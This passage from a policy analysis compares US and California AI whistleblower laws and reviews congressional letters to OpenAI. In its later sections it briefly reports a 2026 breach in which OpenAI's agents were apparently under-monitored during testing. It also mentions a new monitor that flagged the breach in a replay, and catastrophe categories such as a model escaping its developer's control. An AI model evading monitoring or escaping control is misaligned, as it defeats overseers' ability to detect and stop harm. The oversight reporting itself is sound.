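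For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. Under that law, workers need only show that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This standard would help with the problem Margaret Mitchell raised at the September hearing, that a company can easily punish a whistleblower and claim another motive.

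The aviation law also gives workers 90 days to file a complaint, and the bill does not clearly replace that deadline. The bill's own time limits run to several years but apply to lawsuits. An employee who waits four months to see a lawyer could therefore lose a good claim.

### How it would have worked in 2024

The bill would have helped with some of the disputes at OpenAI much more than others.

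| Situation | Would the bill have protected the person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders tells a senator that hundreds of staff could steal GPT-4 | Yes | It covers security weaknesses by name, and he would not have to show any other danger. |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner sends the board a memo on weak security | Probably | The subject qualifies, but a court would have to accept that directors "work for" the company. |
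| A tester tells a senator that one week was too short to evaluate GPT-4o | Doubtful | The testers expected the model to pass, and nobody alleged a specific danger. |
| A researcher tells a senator that OpenAI is not keeping its computing pledge | Doubtful | Breaking a voluntary promise does not by itself violate federal law. |
| Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign the exit agreement and risks his equity | No | He would be at risk for refusing to sign, not for making a report. |
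| OpenAI bars a former employee from selling equity because they spoke to Congress | Yes | The bill forbids retaliation after a job ends as well as during it. |

Kokotajlo's case is surprising because exit agreements were the main argument for the bill, yet the bill would still let a company ask departing staff never to criticise it in public and threaten the equity of anyone who refused. It would only prevent the agreement from removing the right to report to the government.

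The bill also sets no penalty for using a contract that seems to remove that right. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can fine a company for its contract wording alone, but under Grassley's bill a company would face no consequence until it retaliated against someone. Employees who had never heard of the law might still believe that their contract had removed the right.

The tester would have had a stronger claim if federal law had also set rules for testing, as Helen Toner's argument to the senators implied.

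### Eighteen months without a vote

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. Grassley could not schedule a committee vote himself, so the 22 groups addressed their letter to Cassidy.

Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, became the Senate bill's seventh sponsor, according to BillTrack50. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, planned to lead a matching bill in the House. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the Senate bill as in committee.

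Grassley and Coons tried again in June 2026 by submitting an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential and nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's and thought the amendment gave them their best chance of a vote. They praised it for covering contractors, though the 2025 bill already did.

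The Grassley–Coons amendment was still unlikely to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 230 amendments to the defence bill on the same day, 24 June, and notes that the Grassley–Coons amendment was "ordered to lie on the table". Here the phrase means only that senators could call it up later, not that they debated or rejected it. By September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) described the defence bill as "almost done".

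There is no public sign that the Senate adopted the amendment, and even if it did, the amendment would still have had to survive negotiations with the House. The original bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Great American AI Act

Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI with Elizabeth Warren in 2024, helped write a much larger proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she and Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Legislators use a discussion draft to gather comments before formally introducing a bill.

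Much of the whistleblower section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies Grassley's bill almost word for word, including its remedies and its ban on waivers. But Trahan and Obernolte's definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law. It omits the other two kinds of report in Grassley's bill, those about security weaknesses and failures to respond to danger.

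The drafters partly restored the protection for warnings about danger by extending the draft to disclosures "under" two paragraphs of the law on federal employment, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But that law protects government employees, so a company could argue that none of its staff can make a disclosure "under" it. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by copying one sentence from the Senate bill.

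The draft is also stronger than Grassley's bill because it would impose safety duties on AI developers. Its main rules apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and let licensed outside auditors check their work. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. An employee who knew of a violation could report it as a breach of federal law, and would have less need of a separate clause about danger.

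Toner had asked for licensed auditors in 2024, and Trahan had asked OpenAI for an account of every product that bypassed safety review. Under the draft, auditors would send their reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. They would have to describe any limits a company put on their access. The draft exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, and its audit rules would expire after three years.

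The most contentious part of the draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, also for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and cited whistleblower protection as something the federal government could do better. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

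Exchanging California's protections for the draft's might benefit whistleblowers, because the draft covers more people and its whistleblower section has no expiry date. But if courts read the cross-reference narrowly, employees could lose their state right to warn about legal but catastrophic dangers without gaining a federal one.

Pressure for some kind of federal law increased after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had joined Trahan in releasing the draft, pushed for a September committee session on the act and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were discussing a requirement that companies show they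 take reasonable precautions.

OpenAI urged Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory rules before adjourning. Its requests included independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The five senators had asked OpenAI to accept similar measures voluntarily in 2024. Stanciuc did not list whistleblower protection among the requests.

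### California's higher threshold

California passed SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI, in September 2025, while Congress was still discussing drafts. Employees can report breaches of SB 53, as well as legal conduct that creates a danger of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

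The law also protects fewer people, covering only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. David Evan Harris had warned senators in 2024 about similar last-minute changes in California.

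| | Grassley's bill | Great American AI Act draft | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | No sign of passage | Discussion draft released in June | In force |
| People covered | Current and former employees and contractors | The same | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Danger that breaks no law | "Substantial and specific" | Perhaps, through a cross-reference | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
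| Weak security against theft | Covered by name | Only if it breaks federal law | Only if it breaks SB 53 or meets the threshold |

A hypothetical case shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco finds that her company's chatbot wrongly tells people that two common medicines are safe to take together. She estimates that the mistake could kill or seriously injure 20 people before the next update. Her managers understand the problem but leave the chatbot online, and no law requires them to withdraw it. She reports the problem to a federal health agency, and the company fires her for it.

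Grassley's bill would protect her. The danger is specific because she can name the two medicines and explain how people would be harmed, and 20 deaths or serious injuries are surely substantial. Her managers knew and did not respond, and she reported to a regulator. If she won her case, she could get her job back with double the pay she had lost.

SB 53 would not protect her, because an estimate of 20 is below the law's threshold of 50 and the damage would be nowhere near $1 billion. Even an estimate of 60 might not be enough, because the law covers only certain kinds of catastrophe, such as those in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

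With a numerical threshold, companies know which reports the law protects, and a law about catastrophes doesn't cover every workplace dispute over product quality. But an engineer can rarely predict whether a flaw will injure 40 people or 60, and the law would make her livelihood depend on that estimate. The threshold also does little to protect company secrets, because neither Grassley's bill nor SB 53 protects someone who posts them online.

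SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because Grassley's bill covers only violations of federal law. An employee who reported that a company had broken California's safety rules might have to rely on SB 53.

The 2024 inquiries preceded SB 53, but there is no good evidence that they influenced it. California had its own reasons to pass the bill. In the summer of 2024, its legislature was already considering whistleblower protections as part of SB 1047, a broader AI bill, and legislators returned to the subject after the governor vetoed that bill. They would have been as familiar as members of Congress with the open letter and the reports about OpenAI's contracts, though the inquiries may have added some publicity.

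### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the September hearing, followed their framework with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). Developers would have to give the department information about their systems before deploying them, and the programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

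Saunders had praised the original framework because it included an independent oversight body. The bill would instead give oversight to an existing department. That would probably be quicker to set up, but the department would answer to the president. Blumenthal was still promoting the bill in September 2026, saying it "would" require audits, so it had not become law by then.

The Blumenthal–Hawley bill would still hold OpenAI to stricter rules than in 2024, when it answered the Schatz letter voluntarily and the law on false statements probably did not cover its reply. The company would be legally required to give information to a federal department, and a deliberate lie about anything important would clearly be a crime.

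### The letters of 2026

At least five lawmakers led new inquiries to OpenAI in 2026. Most of their requests had a close counterpart in 2024.

| Date | Lead author | Main request | Counterpart in 2024 | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Representative James Comer (Republican) | Records on conflicts of interest | Warren and Trahan's questions about Altman's investments | None public |
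| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Records on the Hugging Face breach | The senators' questions on monitoring and outside testing | None public |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley (Republican) | Details of the breach and similar incidents | His questions to Toner about safety at OpenAI | Statement to the press |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to assess OpenAI's models | The senators' request for government testing | Statement to the press |
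| 29 October | Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Answers on dismissed researchers and safety incidents | Questions on retaliation and staff warnings | None public |

Comer's letter for the House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated much of what Warren and Trahan had requested, but for a different reason. They had worried that Altman's investments might encourage him to release products too quickly. Comer wanted to know whether companies were using charitable money to inflate the value of businesses in which their leaders held stakes.

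He also had a larger example in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had personally invested $375 million. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion of the proposal because they feared their messages would end up in court. This example fits Comer's concern much better than the Reddit deal fitted Warren and Trahan's, because OpenAI's money would have helped set the value of Altman's stake.

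Comer set a deadline of 22 May. OpenAI may have briefed his staff privately, but it has not published a reply.

Blumenthal wanted records about the breach, but by 2026 Republicans controlled the Senate and he no longer chaired the subcommittee. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted an outside audit of the incident. If those reports are right, the company limited the kind of independent check that the five senators had asked about in 2024.

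Hawley announced an investigation the next day. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that he led a subcommittee responsible for disaster management. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, answered Hawley and Van Hollen through the press, saying the company had carried out "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. OpenAI had told the public far more about this incident than about the GPT-4o tests. But OpenAI wrote the report itself and decided what to include, and Hawley was also asking about other incidents.

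### The warnings missing from a reply

Casar's letter contains the strongest evidence from 2026 about the limits of voluntary answers. He had written to OpenAI earlier in the year, and the company replied on 31 August. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote again (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its August reply.

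The omission is similar to one in 2024, when five senators asked OpenAI about staff warnings and did not get an answer. There was also pressure to ship on time, as there had been during the GPT-4o tests.

A company that wanted to inform Congress fully would have mentioned that employees had predicted a monitoring problem, since anyone trying to understand how the breach happened would want to know that. If Casar's first letter did not ask about staff warnings, OpenAI could fairly say that it had answered his questions, and it had no legal duty to volunteer the information. It might also dispute the account of the warnings, which comes from a newspaper report.

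An OpenAI announcement on the same day as Casar's letter gave the employees some support. It said that in a replay of the incident, the company's new monitoring system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging for the new system, but it also suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to stop the agents.

The lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. No reply had become public by early December.

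### Repetition, or a case for new law?

A sceptic could conclude from these letters that writing to OpenAI does not work, because the company answers some questions, leaves out awkward facts and waits for attention to fade. A new group of lawmakers then starts again, often without using what the last group learned. Comer, for example, cited news reports and the House rules but not the Warren–Trahan letter. He could have asked whether OpenAI had ever answered that letter, and even a refusal to say would have been informative.

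The alternative view is that the letters were meant to show why voluntary answers are not enough, and were never likely to reveal many secrets. Grassley followed his letter with a bill, and Trahan went from asking about safety reviews to drafting a law on audits. Blumenthal ended his September 2026 letter by arguing for his own bill, and Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules.

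The letters have mostly failed to obtain documents, and Casar's experience suggests that even a reply can leave out something important. They have clearly helped to produce bills, including some with support from both parties. But Congress has a long history of agreeing that technology companies need rules and then not passing any. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News.

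In their second letter, Casar and his colleagues compared what OpenAI had told them with later reporting and asked about the difference. This is a better model than simply repeating questions, and other lawmakers could do the same with the Kwon letter. For example, they could ask whether the two employees who warned about monitoring had used the hotline Kwon described, and whether their warnings reached the board.

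Comer and Hawley both lead bodies that can issue subpoenas, subject to their committees' rules, and both announced formal investigations. The law on false statements would therefore very probably cover written answers to them. Neither is known to have subpoenaed OpenAI.
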